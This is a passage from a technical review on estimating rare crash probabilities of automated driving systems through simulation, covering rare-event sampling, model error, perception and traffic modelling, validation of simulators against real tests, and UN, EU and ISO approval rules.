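| System | Failure probability | Random inputs per run | Approximate saving |
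|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 280 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 12 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 20 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,200 | 30 |

The pendulum and the aircraft have almost the same failure probability, and both have few random inputs, yet the savings differ by a factor of more than 20. If different research groups had published these two results, readers might have concluded that one group had a much better method.

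The saving depends just as much on the baseline. For the same experiment, O'Kelly and colleagues also reported a speed-up over driving on real roads of 10 to 300 times the number of processors. With 100 processors, that is a speed-up of 1,000 to 30,000, whereas the speed-up over plain Monte Carlo is 2 to 20. Feng and colleagues measured their factor of up to 100,000 against ordinary simulated driving, in which nearly every mile is uneventful. Studies like the cruise-control test start every run seconds before a dangerous moment, so their plain baseline is already much more efficient and there is less to save.

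Counting the runs used for training can also change the savings factor. Warner and colleagues used 1,000 training runs for every 300 they evaluated, so a factor based only on the 300 would look more than four times better than one based on all 1,300. But engineers may be able to reuse the training across several tests. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point by five metres in either direction, their trained adaptive stress testing still caused a collision in all 100 runs of each new scenario. None of these experiments measures how often engineers have to repeat the training after a software update.

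Most of the tests also simplify perception, the part of driving that creates the most random inputs. The cruise control and Autoware.Universe received exact positions from the simulator. The truck planner and the pedestrian-crossing car received positions with added noise, and Innes and Ramamoorthy's planner received the output of a learned error model. Only the 2018 and 2019 experiments on complete systems included neural networks that interpret the simulated scene. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests driving systems, practitioners say they already use techniques such as subset simulation, which is related to importance splitting, and name the large number of scenario variables as a key limitation. This fits the German Aerospace Center's results, where going from two inputs to four was enough to produce one badly wrong interval in 20.

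A saving in simulations also means little if the estimate is wrong, and researchers can check an estimate only where plain Monte Carlo is feasible. In the driving experiments above, the true probability is available for the crosswalk and the four traffic rules, and these probabilities are all above one in 25,000. There is no reference value for the rarer collisions between merging cars, where a rare-event method matters most. Wang and colleagues' 771 million simulated crossings include a scenario with about 1.5 collisions per million runs, which shows that a fast simulator can provide a reference value for such rare events. Testing several methods on those crossings with the same total number of runs, including those used for learning, would give the first fair comparison at that level of rarity.

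The table covers the experiments that allow a full comparison. In the runs column, "learning" means runs of the tested system that a method used to find where failures occur.

| Study | System under test and simulator | Failure probability | Method | Runs per estimate | Plain Monte Carlo baseline | True probability known? | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henning-Günther and colleagues | Cruise control in SILAB, two inputs | About 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Optimisation, then importance sampling | 1,000, including 150 for learning | 1,000 runs | No | About 210 |
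| Zaker and colleagues | Two merging cars, as equations | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ (rarest case) | Importance splitting | Up to 60,000 partial runs, no learning | Number of runs not stated | No | 4,000 at best |
| Liu and colleagues | Autoware.Universe in simulated Mcity, without perception | 3.0 × 10⁻³ per mile | Importance sampling | About 3,500 laps, no learning | None | No | Unknown |
| Warner and colleagues | Commercial truck planner in Object Sim | Below about 1.5 × 10⁻³ | Two learned searches | 1,300 each, including 1,000 for learning | 2,000 runs, no collision | No | No estimate made |
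| Delecki and colleagues | Intelligent Driver Model at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | State-dependent importance sampling | 50,000, including learning | 50,000 runs | Yes, from 10 million runs | About 20 |
| Innes and Ramamoorthy | Lane-change planner in CommonRoad, with learned lidar errors | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.1 × 10⁻³ | Importance splitting | About 1,400 to 2,600, many of them partial, no learning | 250 runs | Yes, from 100,000 runs | Probably none |

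## Does a failure probability computed in simulation hold on the road?

A failure probability computed in simulation can be wrong on the road for two separate reasons. Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the probability that the simulator would produce after infinitely many runs. Model error is the difference between that probability and the real one. More runs, or a better rare-event method, reduce only the sampling error, and the confidence intervals in the previous sections describe only that part. (When importance sampling misses a group of failures, that is a sampling error too, though the interval doesn't show it.)

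Model error can make a simulated failure probability too low or too high. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, where driving is easier in the simulator than on the road and real failures are missed, from false alarms, where the simulator produces failures that never happen on the road. The paper examines 235 studies that measure or try to close the gap between simulated and real driving tests, of which only 34 report a safety outcome such as a collision rate. Most of the others compare images, detections or trajectories, so they don't show whether a closer match makes a failure probability more accurate.

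### What 10% more sensor noise does

In the sensor-noise example, a car fails when one sensor error exceeds 4.753 standard deviations, which happens once in a million runs. If the standard deviation of the real errors is 10% larger than the engineers assumed, the same threshold is only 4.753/1.1 = 4.32 standard deviations out, and errors exceed it 7.8 times in a million runs. Even a billion simulated runs would only confirm the one-in-a-million figure, which is about an eighth of the real rate.

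The table repeats the calculation for other failure probabilities.

| With the assumed noise | If real noise is 10% smaller | If real noise is 10% larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.49 in 100 | 1.7 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18 in 10,000 | 3.6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.064 in a million | 7.8 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.013 in a billion | 25 in a billion |

Rare-event methods are therefore most useful where the estimated failure probability is most sensitive to the simulation's inputs. If an engineer knows the noise only to within 10%, the failure probability could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 8 in a million, a more than hundredfold range.

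To get the one-in-a-million figure right to within 10%, the engineer needs to know the standard deviation of the sensor noise to within about 0.4%, which takes about 28,000 independent readings. Even then, the calculation assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution out to 4.753 standard deviations, where failures begin. The readings can't confirm this, because they would contain about one error beyond 4 standard deviations on the dangerous side and almost certainly none beyond 4.753.

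An engineer can check how sensitive the failure probability is to the assumed noise distribution without running new simulations. Whether a run fails depends on its inputs, not on how probable those inputs are, so the engineer can reuse the importance-sampling runs, recompute each likelihood ratio with a wider noise distribution, and estimate the new probability. This works as long as the proposal distribution still covers the failures that matter.

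### From scenarios to kilometres

A simulation experiment usually gives a failure probability per run of one scenario, while the public cares about failures per kilometre. To convert one into the other, engineers multiply and add:

failures per kilometre = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + u.

Here eᵢ is the exposure (how often scenario i occurs per kilometre), pᵢ is the probability that the car fails in that scenario, and u is the rate of failures in situations that nobody modelled. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) also multiplies each term by the severity of the crash, which turns the failure rate into a measure of harm.

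The numbers in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Occurrences per km | Failure probability | Failures per 100 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| The car ahead brakes hard | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 0.0001 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| Total | | | 8 |

If each failure probability has a relative error of 10%, the total has a standard error of only about 0.55. But if pedestrians step out three times as often as the engineers assumed, the total rises from 8 to 18. The pedestrian scenario contributes the most and is also the hardest to count, because it occurs only once in 10,000 kilometres. Measuring its exposure with a relative error of 10% takes about a million kilometres of recorded driving.

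The term u is harder to estimate, because it is the rate of failures that the simulation doesn't model. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres without an unmodelled failure. The zero-failure formula then gives an upper limit on u of 30 per 100 million kilometres, with 95% confidence. That limit is almost four times the total for the three modelled scenarios, and estimating those scenarios more precisely would not lower it.

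Engineers can also set a limit for each scenario instead of the total. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes that no scenario should cause events of a given severity at more than a tolerable rate. With a limit of 6 failures per 100 million kilometres, all three scenarios in the example pass, although together they cause 8. Splitting a scenario into several narrower ones would make each easier to pass, so the total needs checking too.

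### Scenario tests or random miles?

The weights eᵢ also distinguish a test that finds faults from a test that measures risk. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares scenario-based testing, in which engineers spread tests over a list of scenario types, with mile-based testing, in which situations turn up as often as they do on the road. The paper's term "mile-based" includes simulated miles.

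Their model is simple. The software has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q in a randomly chosen situation. If any test triggers the fault, engineers fix it completely. After t mile-based tests, the expected failure probability is

q(1 − q)ᵗ.

For scenario-based testing, (1 − q)ᵗ becomes the product of (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ over all scenario types, where dᵢ is the chance that one test of type i triggers the fault and tᵢ is the number of such tests.

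For example, suppose there are 100 scenario types, 10,000 tests, and a fault that makes the car fail in 1% of the runs of one type. Scenario-based testing gives that type 100 tests and misses the fault 37% of the time. If the type makes up 0.1% of real driving, mile-based testing gives it about ten tests and misses the fault 90% of the time. If the type makes up 20%, mile-based testing gives it about 2,000 tests and almost never misses the fault. The two approaches are equally likely to find the fault when the type makes up 1% of driving, because both then give it about 100 tests.

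Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. They add that finding more faults doesn't necessarily make software much safer, citing a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years. Fixing a few faults that often cause failures can reduce risk more than fixing many of these rare ones. Scenario tests can also estimate risk, but only if each scenario is weighted by how often it occurs on the road.

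### How often each situation occurs

Researchers usually measure exposure by counting encounters in recorded driving. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates the expected number per hour this way, and assumes that the recordings come from the conditions in which the automated car will operate. But most such recordings show human drivers, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that they may not reflect the situations an automated vehicle will meet, because it may drive differently. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a cautious car that leaves long gaps more often than they did in front of the recorded drivers.

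The failure probability also depends on the speeds and distances involved in cut-ins, not just on how often they happen. A cut-in by a much slower car is more dangerous than one at a similar speed, so engineers have to fit a probability distribution to the speeds and distances. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) found that the choice of fitting method can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

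They took 2,916 cut-ins from HighD, a set of recordings of German motorway traffic, and described each by the speed of the following car, the forward and sideways speeds of the car cutting in, and the distance between the two cars. They fitted the distribution of these values once with kernel density estimation, the sum of small bell curves that Pomalapally and colleagues also used, and once with a normalizing flow, a neural network trained to transform a simple bell curve into the shape of the data. They then simulated the same driver model on cut-ins from each distribution, with 10,000 plain runs followed by 10,000 importance-sampling runs.

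The collision probability from kernel density estimation was roughly 40 times higher on average. Both estimates used the same recordings, driver and simulator, so the difference comes from how each method extrapolates beyond the observed cut-ins, where the collisions happen. Sampling error contributed very little, because the results were almost identical when the researchers repeated the kernel-density calculation 50 times with all the data.

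Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. The normalizing flow better predicted the cut-ins that the researchers had held back. On the most extreme of these, kernel density estimation did better with little data, and the two methods did about equally well once the researchers used more than 40% of the data. Both collision estimates fell as the amount of data grew. The kernel density estimate fell because the method uses wider bell curves when it has fewer observations, and wider curves put more probability on extreme cut-ins. An engineer with a small data set may therefore overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it, but the size of the error is unknown.

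### What the car thinks it sees

Simulating cameras and lidars in full detail is slow, and the simulated data still differ from real data. Many researchers instead give the driving software a list of nearby objects with errors added. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2020) calls the component that adds these errors a perception error model. The model can leave out a real object, add one that doesn't exist, put an object in the wrong class, or give it the wrong position, size or speed. The errors should depend on the object's distance, which sensors cover its part of the scene, and conditions such as light and fog.

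Simulated perception errors should also be correlated over time. Piazzoni and colleagues note that losing track of an object for a long stretch may matter more than the average error. Suppose that a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of video frames. If misses are independent across frames, the chance of missing ten frames in a row is 10⁻¹⁰. If instead a lost pedestrian has a 90% chance of staying lost in the next frame, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%. The average miss rate is 10% in both cases, but ten misses in a row are nearly 400 million times more likely in the second. A simulation that draws errors independently at each time step can therefore be wrong by that factor even if its miss rate is exactly right.

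In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and injected errors between the perception and control software in about half of them. The car collided in roughly 1% of the runs without injected errors. The table shows how each type of error changed the odds of a collision.

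| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 |
| Blind region | 4.9 |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.5 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 |
| Delayed information | 1.8 |
| Positions shifted in a straight line | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

An error's details matter as much as its type. Rotating positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect, probably because of the direction of the crossing traffic. When the missing or phantom vehicle was the third in line, the odds fell to about a quarter of normal. A single accuracy score for a perception system would not show these differences. The odds are not failure probabilities for a real car, because the researchers chose how often the errors occurred. To calculate that probability, an engineer would need to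 know how often a real perception system makes each error in that situation.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes earlier work that used perception error models to estimate how often automatic emergency braking fails. The earlier researchers argued that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the model gets the main characteristics and probabilities of the errors right. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but the noise example shows that this condition is hard to meet when failures are rare.

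Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, used errors from simulated sensors to fit a model that predicts the probability of each perception error from the true state of the scene. Any flaw in the sensor simulation therefore carries over into the model. They caution that when engineers replace parts of a system with an approximate model, the estimated failure probability is only as accurate as that model, and that accuracy is hard to ensure when several road users interact over many time steps.

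### How other drivers behave

Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues examined, 84 concentrate on the perception gap alone and only 15 on the behaviour of other road users alone. Yet many collisions depend on what another driver does in the last few seconds, and ordinary traffic recordings contain almost no examples of that behaviour.

Liu and colleagues, whose simulator produced the crash rate for Autoware.Universe, first built simulated traffic that reproduced everyday driving well but did not necessarily crash as often as real traffic. They therefore added models of human driving errors and adjusted the frequency of each error until the simulated frequency of each crash type came close to real crash statistics. The adjustment helps, but the resulting match isn't independent evidence that the simulator is realistic, because the researchers tuned it to match. The statistics also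 describe crashes between human drivers, who may react differently to an automated car.

A simulator can produce the right number of crashes even if those crashes are unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes existing simulated crashes as biased in driver behavior, vehicle motion, and the frequency of each kind of crash. To correct this, its system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. Real crashes usually develop through a series of reactions between road users, so a car that passes a test in which another vehicle simply swerves into it may still handle such a series badly.

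### Testing the simulator against the road

Engineers can check all three inputs at once by comparing failure rates in simulation and on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure for this, Risk Estimation Fidelity. With p̂ₛ as the estimate from simulation and p̂ᵣ as the estimate from real tests, a simulator reaches (ε, α) fidelity if

Pr(|p̂ₛ − p̂ᵣ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

The difference between the two estimates comes from the sampling error of the simulation, the sampling error of the road tests, and the model error. The example uses near misses instead of crashes, with ε = 0.02 and 95% confidence.

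1. The car meets 500 scenarios on the road and has 17 near misses, a rate of 0.034.
2. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios it has 45, a rate of 0.0225. The probability that the difference is within 0.02 comes out at 0.83, so the simulator fails.
3. Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000 raises the probability to 0.91, which is still too low.
4. Engineers improve the simulator and run 2,000 new scenarios, with 58 near misses. The probability is now just above 0.95, and the simulator passes.
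5. They run 50,000 scenarios and get a rate of 0.0283, with a 95% interval of 0.02685 to 0.02975.
6. To allow for model error, they widen the interval by ε on each side. The real near-miss rate then lies between 0.00685 and 0.04975, with 90% confidence.

The same bell-curve method applied to the 500 road scenarios alone gives 0.021 to 0.047 at 90% confidence, which is narrower at both ends than the final interval. The 50,000 simulations added nothing because ε was too large. A smaller ε would help, but showing that the simulator meets that smaller bound requires more road tests.

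Step 6 also treats close agreement between two estimates as close agreement between the true probabilities. Another version of *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* leaves this step out. It warns that when failures are very rare, a small road sample will generally contain none, so a simulator with a similar inaccuracy may pass. For example, if software fails once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include no failures, and 50,000 simulated ones probably won't either. Both estimates would then be zero, but a simulator that could never produce a failure would also give an estimate of zero and pass.

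### Correcting the estimate with real tests

Instead of accepting or rejecting a simulator, engineers can measure its error and subtract it. They run a small number of scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the paired tests.

Suppose that 3% of 10,000 simulated runs end in a near miss. Engineers also test 200 scenarios both in simulation and with a real car, and find five near misses in simulation and eight with the real car. Adding the difference of 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points, to the simulated rate gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%. A poor simulator makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that engineers pick the 200 scenarios at random from the same distribution as the rest.

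Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this idea to robots that handle objects, using confidence intervals that hold for any number of tests. It saved 20% to 25% of the real trials. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied a similar method to driving. They multiply the simulated results by a factor chosen to minimise the variance, which becomes

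(1/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k + n)) × the variance of one real result,

where n is the number of paired tests, k the number of extra simulations, and ρ the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%.

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. To estimate the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, they combined 138 paired events, each with a real and a simulated result, with 781 events that were only simulated. This gave the same precision as 807 real events, and the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, and the researchers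 say that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. But training the correction used up 50 of the 200 paired tests. Calculated from the variances they report, the net gain is equivalent to about 6% more real tests.

The paired tests also have to be run under similar conditions. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a real car with its simulation in a manoeuvre where the car spins around. The real car turned at no more than 40 degrees per second, compared with 208 in simulation, but it was also driving more slowly, at up to 5.6 metres per second instead of 12.8. Speed alone would account for about 70% of the difference in turning rate, so treating the whole difference as simulator error would greatly overstate that error.

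Neither correction method has been used to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Luo and colleagues estimate averages and leave extreme outcomes for future work, probably because correcting a rare-failure estimate takes so many real tests. If 1,000 paired tests produce no failure in reality or in simulation, the correction is zero, but the real failure probability could still be as high as 0.3%. Ruling out a real probability above one in a million takes about three million real tests without a failure, as many as engineers would need without a simulator.

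Real tests are more useful for checking the simulator's inputs, such as the spread of sensor errors, how long a detector loses track of a pedestrian, or how hard drivers brake, because these can be measured thousands of times. The simulator has to extrapolate from those measurements to the rare combinations that cause a crash. Zhao and colleagues think trust in this extrapolation must come partly from evidence about the physical models and how well they were developed, combined with test results in a Bayesian calculation. They have not yet worked out that calculation for rare failures.

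## What weight can simulated probabilities carry in approving a vehicle?

Manufacturers seeking approval for a vehicle can submit simulated failure probabilities, but authorities consider them alongside track tests, road tests and audits of the company. UN and EU rules leave manufacturers largely free to choose a statistical method if they can defend it, so the weight a simulated probability carries depends on how well an authority can check it.

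### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two related texts on automated driving systems (ADS). UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, probably including the EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template, and countries such as the United States, China and Canada decide separately whether to adopt it. The United Nations (2026) notified the contracting countries on 30 July 2026, and Regulation No. 185 will take effect six months later unless more than one-fifth of them object.

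Both texts cover systems of SAE level 3 and above, not ADAS. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a set of claims about the system's safety with arguments and evidence for each. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the evidence must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must also meet strict credibility criteria, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after release.

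The requirements are mostly qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the global text, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle regulations. None of these accounts mentions a required number of simulation runs or a prescribed method for estimating a failure probability, and neither would fit rules of this kind.

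Under the draft that Sidley analysed, authorities assess whether a simulation is suitable evidence and may demand audits, demonstrations or more tests. A June 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The European Commission has proposed an explanatory note that would let authorities run their own confirmatory tests virtually, as long as the tests stay within what the toolchain can do. Officials were still revising the guidance on both texts in September 2026, so the criteria for a credible simulation may become clearer.

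Manufacturers also have to show coverage of the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they designed the system. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes clauses of the UN regulation that require a method, metrics and targets for this, and combined coverage from simulation, track and road tests. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, and its conclusion that miles driven are not evidence goes further than the clauses it quotes. Coverage alone also doesn't give the probability of a crash. The Interfuser highway tests, for example, covered their scenarios systematically but gave no crash rate. A manufacturer who wants to claim that a car is safer than a careful human needs both coverage and a crash probability.

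### The European and American positions

The EU's 2022 approval rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, cover vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between hubs, and automated parking. They define an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer has to meet an overall target and a target for each safety-relevant scenario. The overall target prevents the problem in the earlier example, where every scenario met its own limit but the total was too high.

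A footnote to the EU rules gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, point out that the figure does not reflect the performance of competent and careful drivers. Such drivers presumably have a lower fatality rate than average, so the UN benchmark, which is based on them, could lead to a stricter limit than the EU footnote.

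Ciuffo and colleagues' guidance is voluntary, but it describes methods that an authority should accept for showing that the remaining risk is low enough:

- Simulate each scenario many times with randomly drawn parameters and models of the system's weaknesses, such as extra sensor noise, and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs.
- Run the current software through complete recordings of earlier test drives and estimate how often it would have crashed.
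- Test on real roads, but split the failure into several independent faults that must coincide, and measure the rate of each.

The first method is effectively statistical model checking, although it isn't called that. Ciuffo and colleagues think it can produce valid collision estimates much faster than road tests can, if the scenarios and the models of weaknesses are accurate and complete enough. They also recommend combining the estimates with qualitative arguments.

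European authorities have so far limited the damage a wrong estimate could do by capping the number of vehicles. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), driverless vehicles entered the market under a small-series scheme that allowed at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The European Commission has begun to lift that limit, starting with automated parking, where the maximum speed is 30 kilometres per hour.

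The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the general federal standards, so they don't have to convince a federal authority of a failure probability before they sell a car, though individual states have their own rules. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, asked for comments on the draft global text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy that text into law. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is much more flexible. The American position may still change, because in October 2026 NHTSA gave the UN drafting group a list of potential chapters that included safety cases and verification and validation.

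### From a target to a number of runs

An authority can't compare a collision probability per simulated cut-in directly with a limit on deaths per hour. Suppose a manufacturer adopts the EU's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and allots a tenth of it to cut-ins. Suppose also that the car meets five cut-ins an hour and that one collision in 100 kills someone. The highest acceptable collision probability per cut-in is then

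10⁻⁸ / (5 × 0.01) = 2 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in five million. Showing this with plain Monte Carlo and no collisions takes about 15 million runs. At the speed and price that Warner and colleagues reported for their truck planner, that is eight days on 1,000 machines, for about $235,000. A good rare-event method could need far fewer runs.

If one collision in 20 is fatal instead of one in 100, the acceptable collision probability falls to one in 25 million, and a test the car passed may no longer be enough. The severity figure comes from crash statistics, not the simulation. Ciuffo and colleagues note that crash databases record severity in different ways and contain few of the most severe events, so the severity figure may be less certain than the simulated probability.

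### ISO 21448 and the car that brakes for nothing

For ADAS, the usual starting point is ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance when a radar mistakes a metal sign for a stopped car. It applies to emergency intervention systems and to driving automation from level 1 to level 5. Engineers identify hazardous behaviours, set an acceptance criterion for the residual risk, look for conditions that trigger each hazard, and modify the design where necessary. They must then show that the residual risk is acceptable in both known and unknown scenarios. After release, they monitor whether their risk estimate was right.

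*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, where the hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it. The derivation has four steps.

1. Choose a benchmark. Unintended braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.
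2. Divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year, M, by the number of rear-end collisions in that year, A. The result, B = M/A, is the average distance between collisions.
3. Set the accepted rate, A_H, to one event per distance B, or to less if a safety factor applies.
4. Assume that unintended braking follows a Poisson distribution, and calculate how far the test cars must drive without an event before the engineers can reject the possibility that the true rate is above A_H.

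The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each number of events when they occur independently and at a constant average rate. At a rate A_H, the probability of no event over a distance τ is e^(−A_H τ). Setting this equal to the permitted risk of a false pass, α, gives

τ = −ln(α)/A_H.

To take invented figures, suppose a country's vehicles travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions. Then B is 3 million kilometres, and with α = 5% the required distance is

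τ = 3.0 × 3 million ≈ 9 million kilometres.

A hundred test cars could cover this distance in a year if each drove 90,000 kilometres. A safety factor of 2 would double the distance. The formula is the zero-failure formula for simulation runs, with kilometres in place of runs, and it has the same drawback. A system that brakes without reason a third as often as the limit allows would still fail this test 63% of the time. Allowing up to five such events raises the distance to about 31.5 million kilometres, and the same system would then pass 86% of the time.

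If the vehicle brakes unintentionally during a test that allows no such events, it fails the test. Engineers can't extend the test, because that would raise the risk of a false pass above α. Depending on how severe the event could have been, they may have to modify the system and restart the test from zero.

The benchmark is strict in counting every unintended braking as a collision, since many harm nobody because there is no car close behind. It is lenient in allowing emergency braking to cause as many rear-end collisions as human drivers do, because the system can't prevent all of those collisions and could therefore leave the roads less safe. The calculation also assumes that the test routes represent the conditions customers will meet, and nine million kilometres on dry motorways would reveal little about city streets in the rain.

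This method is barely practical for a braking assistant and impractical for a system that does all the driving. Showing that a system meets the EU's limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometres at an average of 50 kilometres per hour. Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to arrive at 275 million miles. According to Betschinske and colleagues, under the draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, about as much road testing is appropriate for level 3 systems as for current level 2 systems. Road testing on that scale can't show that deaths are rare enough, so other evidence is also needed.

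### Can engineers drive less?

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of reducing the required distance on four criteria: whether engineers can calculate the method's effect, how much it threatens the validity of the result, whether anything is still missing before they can apply it, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals. They stress that the ratings are subjective. The work was a cooperation with a subsidiary of the car supplier Continental, which funded it.

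In the table, + is favourable, 0 neutral and − unfavourable, so a + under validity means few threats.

| Approach | Calculable effect | Validity | Ready to apply | Works on a black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the hazardous events that would cause harm | + | 0 to + | + | + |
| Split the hazardous behaviour into a trigger and a response | + | 0 to + | 0 to + | − to + |
| Rely on redundant, independent components | + | 0 | + | − |
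| Accept a lower confidence | + | − | + | + |
| Test sequentially | + | 0 | + | + |
| Use Bayesian statistics | + | − to + | − to + | + |
| Choose routes with many hazards | − to + | − | − | 0 to + |
| Extrapolate from near misses (extreme value analysis) | + | − to + | 0 | − to + |
| Simulate the field test | + | 0 | − | − |
| Test scenarios | 0 to + | 0 | 0 | − to + |

They conclude that every approach has missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace field testing. The ratings for the first approach and for sequential testing are better than that conclusion suggests, but both still require field testing.

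The first approach can greatly reduce the required distance. Suppose that in 20% of unintended brakings another car is close behind, and that in 10% of those cases its driver can't stop in time. Only 2% of unintended brakings then cause a collision, so the accepted rate of unintended braking rises fiftyfold, to one per 60,000 kilometres, and the required distance falls from 9 million to 180,000 kilometres. But both percentages may be uncertain. If 4% of unintended brakings actually cause a collision, a system that only just meets the new limit causes twice as many collisions as intended.

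The second approach resembles importance splitting because it writes a rare rate as a product. For example, the rate of unintended braking equals the rate at which the system wrongly predicts a collision, multiplied by the probability that it brakes after a wrong prediction. If wrong predictions occur once per 1,000 kilometres, the limit of one braking per 3 million kilometres allows braking after at most one wrong prediction in 3,000. Showing this requires about 9,000 wrong predictions without any braking, which take 9 million kilometres to collect, so splitting the rate doesn't reduce the distance needed if all the data come from test drives.

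The saving comes from estimating the second factor with other data. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a proposal to run the new software on recordings from older cars. Engineers would have to show that the old recordings produce the same mix of wrong predictions, and no established method exists for that. A simulation could also supply the second factor, but it has the same difficulty. If the two factors have error risks of α₁ and α₂, the bound on their product holds with a confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂), so the total error risk can be divided between road data and simulation.

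Choosing routes with many hazards is the physical counterpart of importance sampling, but nobody can calculate the exact likelihood ratio on a real road. This may help explain the method's poor rating for validity.

Of the approaches that Betschinske and colleagues rate, the simulated field test is closest to statistical model checking. Its effect is calculable, but they rate it unfavourably for readiness and for use on a black box. They give the unfavourable black-box rating to any approach that requires the complete software with all its interfaces, and a simulator needs that software to run the system. The rating is therefore compatible with the claim that statistical model checking doesn't use the internals of the system under test. Needing the complete software is still a practical problem for an authority or a car maker that buys a finished braking system from a supplier.

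### What a simulated estimate adds

Unlike a list of passed tests, a simulated probability comes with an explicit error bound. An authority can ask for a tighter bound and know roughly how many more runs it will take. But the bound doesn't cover model error, which can be much larger.

Simulations are also repeatable. If the simulator and the driving software behave identically on every replay, a reviewer who uses the same random numbers gets the same collisions and can examine each one. Nobody can replay a near miss on a public road exactly. Simulation also lets engineers estimate a failure probability before a prototype exists, when a design that fails in one of every 1,000 cut-ins is still cheap to change.

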